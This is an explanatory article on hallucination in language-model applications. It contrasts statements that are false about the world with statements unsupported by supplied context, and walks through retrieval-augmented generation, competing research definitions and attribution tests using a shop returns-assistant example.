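# Hallucination in LLM applications: confident false statements and statements not grounded in supplied context

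## Language models, supplied context and retrieval

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Such models run chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Companies also build them into other services, such as support assistants on shop websites, summaries above search results, and tools that condense articles or reports. People use the word "hallucination" for two different faults in these models' writing, which are confidently stating something false about the world and stating something that the documents given to the model do not support. People often confuse the two, and in a survey of the subject, *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) finds no single definition in the research literature.

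### How a model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. In a worked example with a four-word vocabulary, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one word, say "all", adds it to the end of the text, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. Now "the" has the highest probability. This process repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the text.

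The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, while words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

Always taking the likeliest token gives generic and repetitive text, so most systems draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. They can sharpen the probabilities first. The network gives each candidate token *w* a raw score *u*(*w*), and the probability of *w* is

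P(*w*) = exp(*u*(*w*)/τ) / Σ exp(*u*(*v*)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary and τ is a setting known as the temperature. At τ = 1 the word "all" keeps its 0.44. At τ = 0.5 it rises to 0.59 and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95, Jurafsky and Martin calculate, so that almost every run would give the same word. A low temperature makes the output more predictable. It does nothing to make it true, since the probabilities only measure how well a token continues the text so far.

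Most models in use today work from left to right like this. Diffusion models, another kind of text model mentioned in course notes from Calvin University, refine their output over many steps.

### Parametric knowledge and the prompt

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. In the first and longest stage of training, software runs the network over this text and adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. A network that does well at completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" must in some form have stored the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote the book, as a by-product of learning to predict text. When someone later asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a highly probable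 next word, and "Darwin" is highly probable after it.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without a supplied document. In the university lecture slides *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Zhong compares the model to a student who has memorised the whole library but is not allowed to open a book during the exam.

The knowledge a language model gains in training stops at the date of training and covers only what was in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this text mostly lacks a company's customer-service documents. It also lacks anything that happened last week. More training could add such material, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks. Further training requires access to the model's parameters, which the sellers of many models do not provide. Its cost grows with the amount of data, and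 it tends to damage the model's existing abilities.

The other way to get information to a model is to put it in the prompt, which is the text that the model continues. Part of the prompt comes from the user. Another part, the system prompt, comes from whoever runs the service, and the software places it before the user's text without showing it. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is about 1,700 words long. Prompts can also hold whole documents, because current models accept tens or hundreds of thousands of words at a time. Supplied context is the text that a person or program gives the model along with the question, such as retrieved documents, a policy page or an article to summarise.

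Prompting changes the text a model processes and its temporary activations, but not its parameters. Once a document is no longer in the prompt, the model can't use its content in the next answer unless it also learned that content in training. An answer written with a document in the prompt can therefore draw on both the document and what the model learned in training, and the wording doesn't show which of them a given phrase came from.

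### A shop's returns assistant

Suppose that a shop runs an assistant on its website to answer questions about returns. The shop's staff have put one page of policy into the prompt. It reads:

> Unopened items may be returned within 30 days with a receipt. Sale items cannot be returned.

A customer asks whether they can return a kettle they bought at full price twelve days ago. They still have the receipt and have not opened the box.

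The assistant might answer: "Yes. You can return an unopened item within 30 days if you have the receipt." This answer is grounded, meaning the supplied context supports it. Anyone can check it against the first sentence of the page.

Or the assistant might answer, "Yes. Print a free returns label from your account and post the kettle back to us." The page doesn't mention labels, accounts or postage. The model has invented that part, probably because many shops' returns pages in its training text offer something similar, which makes it a likely continuation. The shop may or may not send out free labels, but the customer can't tell from the answer, which is as fluent and definite as the grounded one.

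### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the few passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model. An application needs this when it has too much text to include in every prompt, as with a search engine or a retailer with thousands of product pages. A shop with a single page of policy can include that page every time.

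The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a model of 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. In one experiment, they updated the system's answers by swapping the documents, without retraining the model. They took 82 world-leader positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", first with the 2016 Wikipedia and then with the 2018 one. The system named the right leader about 70% of the time when the copy matched the year in question, and at most 12% of the time when it didn't.

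The parameters still contributed. On a standard set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, the researchers gave it the word "Hemingway" and tracked which passages influenced each token of the output. A passage about Hemingway's first novel strongly influenced the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises* but had hardly any influence on the rest, apparently because the model could finish the title from its training.

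Current systems are more elaborate but have the same two phases, which Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call document indexing and output generation. Indexing takes place before any customer asks a question.

**Splitting.** Software cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues used blocks of 100 words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests 300 to 500 tokens, with each passage overlapping the next by 10 to 15% to reduce the harm done by a cut. Some splitters follow the structure of the text. The one in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) keeps paragraphs whole where it can, then sentences, then words. If the returns policy were longer and a cut fell just before "Sale items cannot be returned", the rule and its exception would end up in different passages, and a search might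 bring back only one of them.

**Indexing.** For each passage, the software computes a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores the two together. The two main kinds of vector are sparse and dense. Sparse vectors hold word counts, weighted to favor rare words. A common weight for a word is log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. In Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and gets a weight of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and gets zero. Dense vectors come from a neural network trained to give texts of similar meaning similar numbers, whatever words they use.

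**Search.** When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the passages with the closest vectors. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question vector *q* and the passage vector *d*, which is *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|). The customer with the kettle asked about bringing it back, but the policy page contains the word "returned". A sparse search could miss that connection, while a dense one would probably find it. Sparse search is often safer for product codes and proper names, so many systems run both and merge the results. Some also have a model rephrase the question first. A slower, more accurate program then re-sorts the best candidates. For a new system, van Duijn and colleagues recommend re-sorting the top hundred and passing on six to twelve.

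Tang and colleagues describe pasting the retrieved passages into the prompt as the default way to supply them to a model. This works with any model that can take a long enough prompt. In the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt begins "Based on the following context, answer the question." The five best passages follow in document order, then the user's question and a cue for the answer. Commercial systems add instructions about tone, or about what to do when the passages hold no answer. More invasive designs feed the passages into the inner layers of the network or write them into its parameters.

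**Generating.** The model continues the prompt one token at a time, as before. The passages make some continuations much more probable, such as "30 days" in an answer about the kettle, but they do not rule out the others. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* that retrieval improves accuracy but does not eliminate unsupported statements.

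**Adding citations.** Because the software puts the passages into the prompt, it can also show them next to the answer, so that a reader can check the answer against them. Many systems also have the model attach a source to each statement. Van Duijn and colleagues print an outline program in which a single step returns both the answer and its citations. The model generates such citations itself, so a reader who wants to rely on one has to open the source.

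In the arrangement described so far, the designer fixes the order of the steps. In newer "agentic" systems, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, and one question may lead to several searches. Tang and colleagues treat this as a difference in who controls the process. The stages stay the same, and the answer still comes from a model with retrieved text in its prompt.

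### Summarisers and search overviews

A tool that summarises a news article has no search step, since the user or the publisher provides the text. Like the returns assistant, though, it is supposed to base its output on the text it is given. Xiong and colleagues accordingly use "RAG" for any case in which a model answers from a request plus a provided context. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, describes the second half of a RAG system as a kind of summarising, directed at a question and drawing on several documents at once.

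Search engines now show overviews above their links. The engine finds web pages in the ordinary way, and a language model writes a short answer from them. As with any system that supplies context to a model, one can ask whether the answer is grounded in that context.

### General chat and consumer-facing products

General chat is open-ended use of an assistant that does not work from one organisation's documents or services. The user decides what to ask and what material to paste in, if any. Users often paste in nothing, and the answer then comes from parametric knowledge. Some assistants also search the web. The assistant does not represent the shop, bank or airline that the question is about.

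A consumer-facing product is a service offered to the public in which a company's AI answers from sources that the company chose or its software retrieved. In the case of the returns assistant, the shop chose the policy page, wrote the system prompt and put its name above the chat window, and the customer may never see the page. Shopping assistants work the same way but use more data, fetching product details, prices and stock levels during the conversation. Search overviews fit the definition less neatly because the search company's software selects sources that other people wrote. An overview of the shop's returns policy, for example, appears under the search company's name even though the shop wrote the policy.

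Both settings could use the same model. The customer with the kettle could paste the policy page into a general assistant, ask the same question and get the same answer, including the free returns label. In that case, the customer chose the source and has it at hand, and the shop has promised nothing. On the shop's own website, the label looks like an offer from the shop.

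## Two meanings of hallucination: false about the world, or unsupported by the supplied text

If the shop does send free returns labels, the assistant's statement about them is true, but the policy page still does not support it. Whether the statement is a hallucination then depends on the definition. Researchers who work on text first used the word for output that departs from its source. They later used it for false statements in general, and both uses are current.

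### Translations detached from their source

Computer-vision researchers used the word earlier, and in a favourable sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Baker and Kanade's work on sharpening low-resolution images, where a program is supposed to fill in plausible detail that the original lacks. Vision researchers later also used it for the error of detecting an object that is not in the picture.

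In machine translation, "hallucination" meant an error from the start. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which later papers usually cite under co-author Katherine Lee's name, applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example. The German sentence means that one can only detect something if the controls are more rigorous, but the program's translation begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and goes on to call fighting a privilege.

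Raunak and colleagues also describe an automatic test, adapted from the 2018 work. A program translates a sentence and checks that the result overlaps at least slightly with a human translation. It then adds one common word to the front of the source sentence and translates again. If the new translation shares almost no word sequences with the old one, the program flags it as a hallucination. The researchers tried 30 common words on two sets of 100 training sentences. At least one failure occurred for 51 sentences in the set the model had memorised most strongly and for one sentence in the randomly chosen set.

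This test does not depend on whether the output is true about the world, and it excludes small mistakes. Raunak and colleagues, for example, list mistranslated names as a separate fault. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) likewise places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors and warns that they differ from what the word describes in summarising or question answering.

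### Summaries that add to the article

Researchers on summarisation define hallucination much more broadly. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, say a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

They drew 500 articles at random from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. For each article they assembled five summaries, four by different programs and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked the words that the article did not support. They labeled these as "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misuse material from the article, or "extrinsic" ones, which bring in material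 from outside it.

One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. One program wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another program called the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel appears nowhere in the article.

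The percentages below are shares of the 500 summaries by each writer in which all three annotators had marked at least one word.

| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, a transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
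| BertS2S, a transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| The journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists did no better overall than the programs because the collection's "summaries" are the sentences that introduce each article, and journalists put facts there that the rest of the article does not repeat. Even their intrinsic cases can be harmless. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without linking the two, and the journalist writes "President Obama". Programs trained on such pairs learned from examples in which the summary added something to the article about three-quarters of the time. The programs date from 2017 to 2020 and are far weaker than current models, so their rates are only of historical interest.

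Ji and colleagues kept the two terms in their survey but defined them differently. They call a statement an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article does not mention those trials.

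The shift turns some intrinsic cases into extrinsic ones, and vice versa. For Ji and colleagues, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would be extrinsic, because the article about the mayoral race doesn't rule out that Khan was once mayor. "Nigel Goldsmith" would be intrinsic, because it conflicts with an article about Zac Goldsmith. The percentages in the table are therefore not rates of contradiction, although later writers often read them that way.

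In plainer terms, Ji's two kinds are contradictions and unsupported additions. If the returns assistant tells a customer they can return sale items within 30 days, it contradicts the policy page. The free returns label is an unsupported addition. Both are grounding failures because the page does not support what the assistant presents as the shop's policy. Many papers use "faithful" to mean "grounded".

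### How the word came to cover factual errors

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and they note that the source differs between tasks. It is the document for a summariser, a table for a program that turns statistics into sentences, and can be the earlier conversation for a dialogue system. They found that in research on question answering the source was usually world knowledge, in which case "unfaithful" means false.

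The meaning of "factual" has shifted in the opposite direction. Maynez and colleagues use it for what is true of the world, but Ji and colleagues note that other researchers judge factuality against the source document, so a "factuality" score in such work measures grounding.

Chat assistants made the wider sense the usual one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the older categories suited programs built for a single task, whereas people ask a general assistant about anything and its mistakes are mostly factual. They therefore divide hallucinations into two groups. The first, factuality hallucinations, conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Their examples include the claims that Thomas Edison invented the first practical telephone and that the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger",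 an animal for which no evidence exists.

Faithfulness hallucinations, in this scheme, depart from what the user supplied or asked for, or from the rest of the answer. One example is a summary that places the Nile's source in the mountains of central Africa when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. Another is a model replying that the capital is Paris when asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, though the reply is true and most people would call it a failure to follow instructions. An arithmetic slip, such as going from 2*x* = 8 to *x* = 3, also counts. The category has become so broad that a count of "faithfulness hallucinations" may include many errors other than departures from a document.

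OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". It also describes the model as giving such answers confidently, which adds a condition that is hard to pin down. The accompanying technical paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), opens with an example in which they asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The example involves no supplied document, and the definition does not mention one. Because the definition requires a statement to be false, a true statement that the supplied context does not support is not a hallucination under it.

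### The changing meaning of "extrinsic"

Some researchers judge output against the model's training data instead of the world or the supplied context. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose separating hallucination from factual error altogether. They argue that a test of factuality needs an authority outside the model, because facts change and people dispute them. Hallucination, in their view, depends only on whether the output is consistent with what the model had access to in training or in the prompt. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but give "extrinsic" a new meaning.

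| Source | "Intrinsic" | "Extrinsic" |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misuses material from the document | brings in material from outside the document |
| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source | the source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Huang and colleagues | conflicts with the source | neither the source nor outside knowledge bases can verify it |
| Bang and colleagues | contradicts the input or lacks support in it | is inconsistent with the training data |
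| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the user's prompt | contradicts the training data or external reality |

Ji and colleagues would call the free returns label extrinsic because the page does not mention labels, while Bang and colleagues, who include Ji, would call it intrinsic because the input does not support it.

Using training data as the standard gives odd results in some cases. If the training text contains a falsehood and the model repeats it, Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey that also refers to training data, counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. The standard is also hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues assume that it included Wikipedia. One of their tests generates 5,000 fresh questions from Wikipedia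 pages and puts them to the model with no document attached. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 45% of the questions it attempted. This rate measures "extrinsic hallucination" in the new sense and does not show how often the same model would add information when summarising an article.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) sees the many overlapping classification schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Brunello adds that none of these schemes provides an objective measure that would identify a hallucination beyond dispute. To interpret a hallucination rate, a reader therefore has to find out what the researchers compared the output with.

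### Grounded or not, factual or not

A statement can be grounded in the supplied text or not, and either kind can be true or false. The returns assistant, with its one page of policy, can produce all four combinations.

| | True of the shop | False of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the page | "You can return an unopened item within 30 days with a receipt." The rule is in force. | The same sentence, after the shop has cut the limit to 14 days and nobody has updated the page. |
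| Not grounded in the page | "You can also hand the kettle in at our station branch." The branch does take returns, but the page does not mention it. | "Print a free returns label from your account." The shop has no such labels. |

Under both definitions, an accurate report of a current rule is not a hallucination and the non-existent label is. The definitions differ on the other two answers. Under OpenAI's wording, the outdated 30-day limit is a hallucination and the station branch is not. Someone who tests summaries or retrieval systems for grounding would pass the 30-day limit and fail the station branch.

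The error is in the shop's outdated page, which the model reported accurately. The fix is to update the page, because a model that followed it more closely would still lead the customer to arrive on day 20 and be turned away. The model might have learned the new 14-day limit from its training data. If it then answered "14 days", its answer would be correct even though it contradicted the supplied context.

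The customer gets correct information about the station branch, but the page gave the model no basis for it. The model may have learned it from a page about the branch in its training data, or it may have produced a detail that is common on shops' websites and happened to be true here. Neither the customer nor anyone checking the answer against the page can tell which happened, and in the second case the model could just as easily have named a branch that refuses returns.

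### How often unsupported additions are true

Two studies of BBC summaries seem to disagree about how often unsupported statements are false. Maynez and colleagues had three people check each of 1,869 program-written summaries in which annotators had marked hallucinations, using the article, Wikipedia and Google. A summary counted as factual only if all three judged it so. The researchers report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, meaning content the article doesn't support, were erroneous. Even for BertS2S, the program that came out best, only 7.8% of summaries were true but unsupported.

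In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked individual details instead. They used BART, another pretrained model, to generate 800 summaries of articles from the same collection, and picked out all 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers. Five annotators, including two of the paper's authors, sorted these by hand.

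| Status of the detail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misuses material from the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 details that came from outside the articles, 51% were true. The real share could be slightly higher, because the annotators grouped details they could not verify with the false ones. In one case, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker" and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and they would help a reader who does not follow European politics.

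Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from whether they counted whole summaries or individual details. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested produced a summary about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's" bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The year is correct, although the article did not give it. No Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin exists, so the summary as a whole is false, but a count of individual details would include the year as a true addition. The studies also used different systems and different rules for agreement between annotators.

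Cao and colleagues' result is the better evidence on single additions, though it is limited to names, dates and the like, and does not cover invented events or relations between people. It also comes from national news, which a model's training text covers extensively. A model has seen much less about one shop's returns policy, so its additions there are probably true less often. Still, an unsupported statement may be true, so one cannot infer a rate of falsehoods from a rate of grounding failures without checking the statements against the world.

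Maynez and colleagues accepted additions to a summary if they were true and improved it, but noted that researchers had not reached a consensus on this.

### One definition with the standard left open

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to fit all these uses into one formula in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They argue that every definition already assumes some source of truth, and that much of the confusion comes from leaving that source unstated. Anyone who calls an output a hallucination should therefore specify the following:

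- The reference world *W* is whatever counts as the truth for the task. It may be a document, a database, a chessboard or the real world. Formally, *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is a set of possible states, *H* a set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and *R* the rules on which combinations of the two are admissible.
- The view function *V* picks out the part of that world which the model can see when it answers input *x*, so that *V*(*W*, *x*) ⊆ *S* × *H*.
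- The conflict policy *P* settles which source wins when two disagree, for example that a retrieved document overrides the model's memory.
- The truth function *T* assigns to each claim *c* in the output one of three values: true, false or unknown.

Let *C*(*y*) be the set of claims in an output *y*. Then *y* hallucinates if and only if

there is a claim *c* in *C*(*y*) for which *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

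A single false claim is enough to make an answer a hallucination. Suppose someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, without giving it any documents, and it names Haruki Murakami. The reference world is the official record of prizes, and the view is empty. The record lists Jon Fosse as the winner, so the claim is false and the answer is a hallucination. When a model summarizes an article, the reference world is that article, the view is its full text, and the policy is that outside information may not override it.

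Liu and colleagues open with an example that divides researchers. A model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that he "is a fictional character and has no real address". A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it true. Under the definition, they agree about the view, since the model is given the passage in both cases, but they have chosen different reference worlds and conflict policies.

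| Claim | The passage is the reference and overrides outside knowledge | The real world is the reference and overrides the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | true | false |

The model's answer consists of the claims in the first two rows. The claim about the address is false relative to the passage, so by that standard the answer is a hallucination. But both claims are true of the real world. If the model had answered "221B Baker Street", the verdicts would have been reversed. Few readers would object to that answer, because they would take the question to be about the stories and so judge the answer against a third reference world, the fiction itself, in which the address is correct.

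The definition makes the choice of reference explicit, but it does not settle which choice is right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict policies can be subjective, that open-ended questions have no complete reference, and that someone still has to divide an answer into claims. The outdated 30-day limit is true if the reference is the policy page and false if it is the shop's current rules, so a company that reports a low hallucination rate for its assistant should be able to name the reference it used.

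### Whether an unverifiable claim should count

Under this definition, a "false" claim is a hallucination but an "unknown" one is not. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Both claims about Freedstadt are false, so the reply contains a hallucination. Liu and colleagues consider the population claim unknown because the document gives no figure, so that claim alone would not count as a hallucination.

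Tests of retrieval systems are often stricter. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking answers against retrieved text, labels each claim "entailed" if the text supports it, "contradicted" if the text contradicts it, or "baseless" if it is absent from the text. With the retrieved text as the reference world, these labels correspond to true, false and unknown. But a single contradicted or baseless claim fails the whole answer, even if the baseless claim is true in the real world.

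The main example concerns the rules for a free trial. According to the retrieved text, only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first. The trial lasts 14 days, and eligible users may request one seven-day extension.

| Claim in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | contradicted |
| Verification is not required | contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | supported |
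| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | absent |

If the answer had contained only the last three claims, it would pass under the unified definition with the retrieved text as reference, and fail under the rule of Yu and colleagues. (Whether a text supports a claim can be a hard question in itself, as with the extension, which rests on several sentences taken together.)

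The argument for counting only false claims as hallucinations is that documents are incomplete. A document may not mention email support even if the trial includes it. Liu and colleagues want to call an output a hallucination only when it misdescribes the reference world, and to label a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown. Cao and colleagues' findings also support this view, because a test that rejects every detail missing from the source would have penalised 441 correct details along with the 421 false or unverifiable ones.

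Yu and colleagues defend the strict rule for settings where the retrieved documents are the authoritative record. Whether a subscription includes priority support varies between plans and changes over time, so what a model learned in training is a poor guide. The rule also makes checking possible, because an auditor needs only the answer and the documents. A customer who reads that the trial includes priority support will take it as part of the offer, however a researcher would classify the statement.

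The rules in *R* can close the gap. In their example of a news summary, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article describes events completely and authoritatively. The article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. In the summary, the chief executive praises a strong performance. An executive could in principle do both, but they mark the praise as false because a complete article would have reported it. The same stipulation for a policy page would change the free returns label from unknown to false. It would also label as false the claim about the station branch and any other true claim about the shop that the page omits.

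A test can also penalise unfounded claims without calling them false. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from grid-shaped game worlds, chess positions and computer terminal sessions, where software tracks the full state of the reference world. Some questions in the game worlds are about things the model has had no chance to observe, such as the contents of an unvisited room. The correct reply is "can't determine", and any definite claim is marked wrong. The results also show that hallucination rates can differ widely between types of question, which a single overall rate doesn't show. In the game worlds, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an overall rate of 5.0%, but its rate was 0.4% on things directly in view and 25.3%, its highest, on the consequences of actions.

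For a shop's assistant, the strict rule seems better because the customer relies on every sentence and the shop can add missing facts to the page. However, the results cannot be used to measure how often the assistant makes false statements. For a general assistant asked to explain a news article, the rule would penalise much of what makes the answer useful, because it fails true background that the article does not contain.

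### Objections to the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception-like experience without an external stimulus. Critics of the term object that a language model that invents a birthday has not perceived anything. Kalai and colleagues use the term but concede that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Ji and colleagues defend the term by analogy, arguing that hallucinated text appears to be based on a real source, much as a hallucination feels real to the person who has it.

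Beren Millidge proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" in a 2023 blog post, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*. In neurology, confabulation is when patients with damaged memory fill the gaps with invented accounts that they believe. The term compares the model's errors to failures of memory rather than perception. This fits an invented birthday well, but it fits contradictions of the supplied text less well, because when an assistant misreports a rule in its prompt, the information was not missing.

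Others prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues for this term. The term describes how a model produces text, so it applies to correct answers as much as to wrong ones. Using it might make the public more cautious, but it could not replace "hallucination" in a measurement, because it does not distinguish the correct answer about the kettle from the invented returns label.

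Liu and colleagues consider the word "hallucination" too well established to ban or replace. Neither substitute would remove the ambiguity anyway. Someone who reports that an assistant confabulates in 5% of its answers still has to explain whether those answers were false or only unsupported by the supplied documents.

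## When a text supports a statement

Counting unsupported statements requires a way to decide what a document supports. The decision is easy when an answer copies the 30-day rule from the shop's page, but harder when the answer rewords the page, calculates something from it or leaves something out.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a test that relies on ordinary readers' intuitions about language. The reader puts "according to the source" before a statement and judges whether the result is accurate. For example, "According to the returns page, you can return an unopened item within 30 days with a receipt" is accurate, but "According to the returns page, you can print a free label" is not, even if the shop does send out labels. Rashkin and colleagues call a statement that passes "Attributable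 to Identified Sources".

In the formal version, *P* is the set of passages that the system offers as its source, and *s* is a statement made at time *t*. The statement is attributable to *P* if and only if a typical listener would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The definition includes the time because the truth of some statements, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", depends on when they are made.

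Many replies make sense only in the context of their conversation. Suppose someone asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The annotator first uses the conversation to expand this into a full sentence, "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released", and then applies the test to that sentence. A reply too vague to expand this way cannot pass. The test doesn't cover questions and commands, so an annotator would have to turn "Print a free returns label" into the statement that customers can print one.

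Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each answer. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the source supported an answer 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed less often with two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 examples in each of two tasks: 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers to questions. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, and the authors were usually stricter than the annotators.

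### Entailment and similar wording

Researchers call the underlying relation textual entailment. A text entails a statement if someone who reads the text and assumes it is true would conclude that the statement is true. The statement need not appear in the text. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over documents, accepts any claim that the documents support directly or that follows from them by valid deduction, for example by combining facts from two passages.

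Entailment is different from similarity of wording. "Sale items can be returned" differs from a sentence on the shop's page by one syllable but contradicts it. "We don't take back anything you bought in the sale" shares hardly any words with that sentence, but the page entails it. Similarity is also mutual, while entailment often holds in only one direction. A rule about all unopened items covers an unopened kettle bought at full price, but a rule about kettles would not cover other items, such as toasters.

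A reader also has to consider the whole text. The first sentence of the returns page, read alone, appears to let a customer return an unopened kettle bought in the sale, but the second sentence rules it out. In Yu and colleagues' free-trial example, the claim about the seven-day extension depends on three separate sentences, and no two neighbouring ones are enough.

Ordinary readers also infer things that strict logic does not allow. The returns page never says that the shop refuses opened items, but most customers would infer it, because the shop would have little reason to write "unopened" if it accepted both. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators not to assume anything beyond what the text conveys, but this does not settle whether the page supports the statement, because the page arguably does convey that opened items are refused. An assistant can avoid the problem by saying that the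 page only provides for returns of unopened items.

### Hard cases

**Paraphrase.** The page does not support the sentence "You can bring back a sealed product within 30 days if you have proof of purchase", because the policy requires a receipt and "proof of purchase" could also include a bank statement. The words "sealed" and "bring back" do not change the policy's meaning. Rashkin and colleagues are just as strict. In one of their training examples, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the answer gives "late 1904". The answer fails because the source does not support "late", although the subway did open that October.

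**Arithmetic.** The passage about Harrison gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It does not give his age, but only one age fits the two dates, so the passage supports "25 years old". A return deadline is less certain. If a customer bought a kettle on 3 March, the assistant might say that the last day to return it is 2 April, 30 days later. But a shop that counts the day of purchase as the first day would set the deadline at 1 April. The page does not specify how to count, so it does not quite support the exact date.

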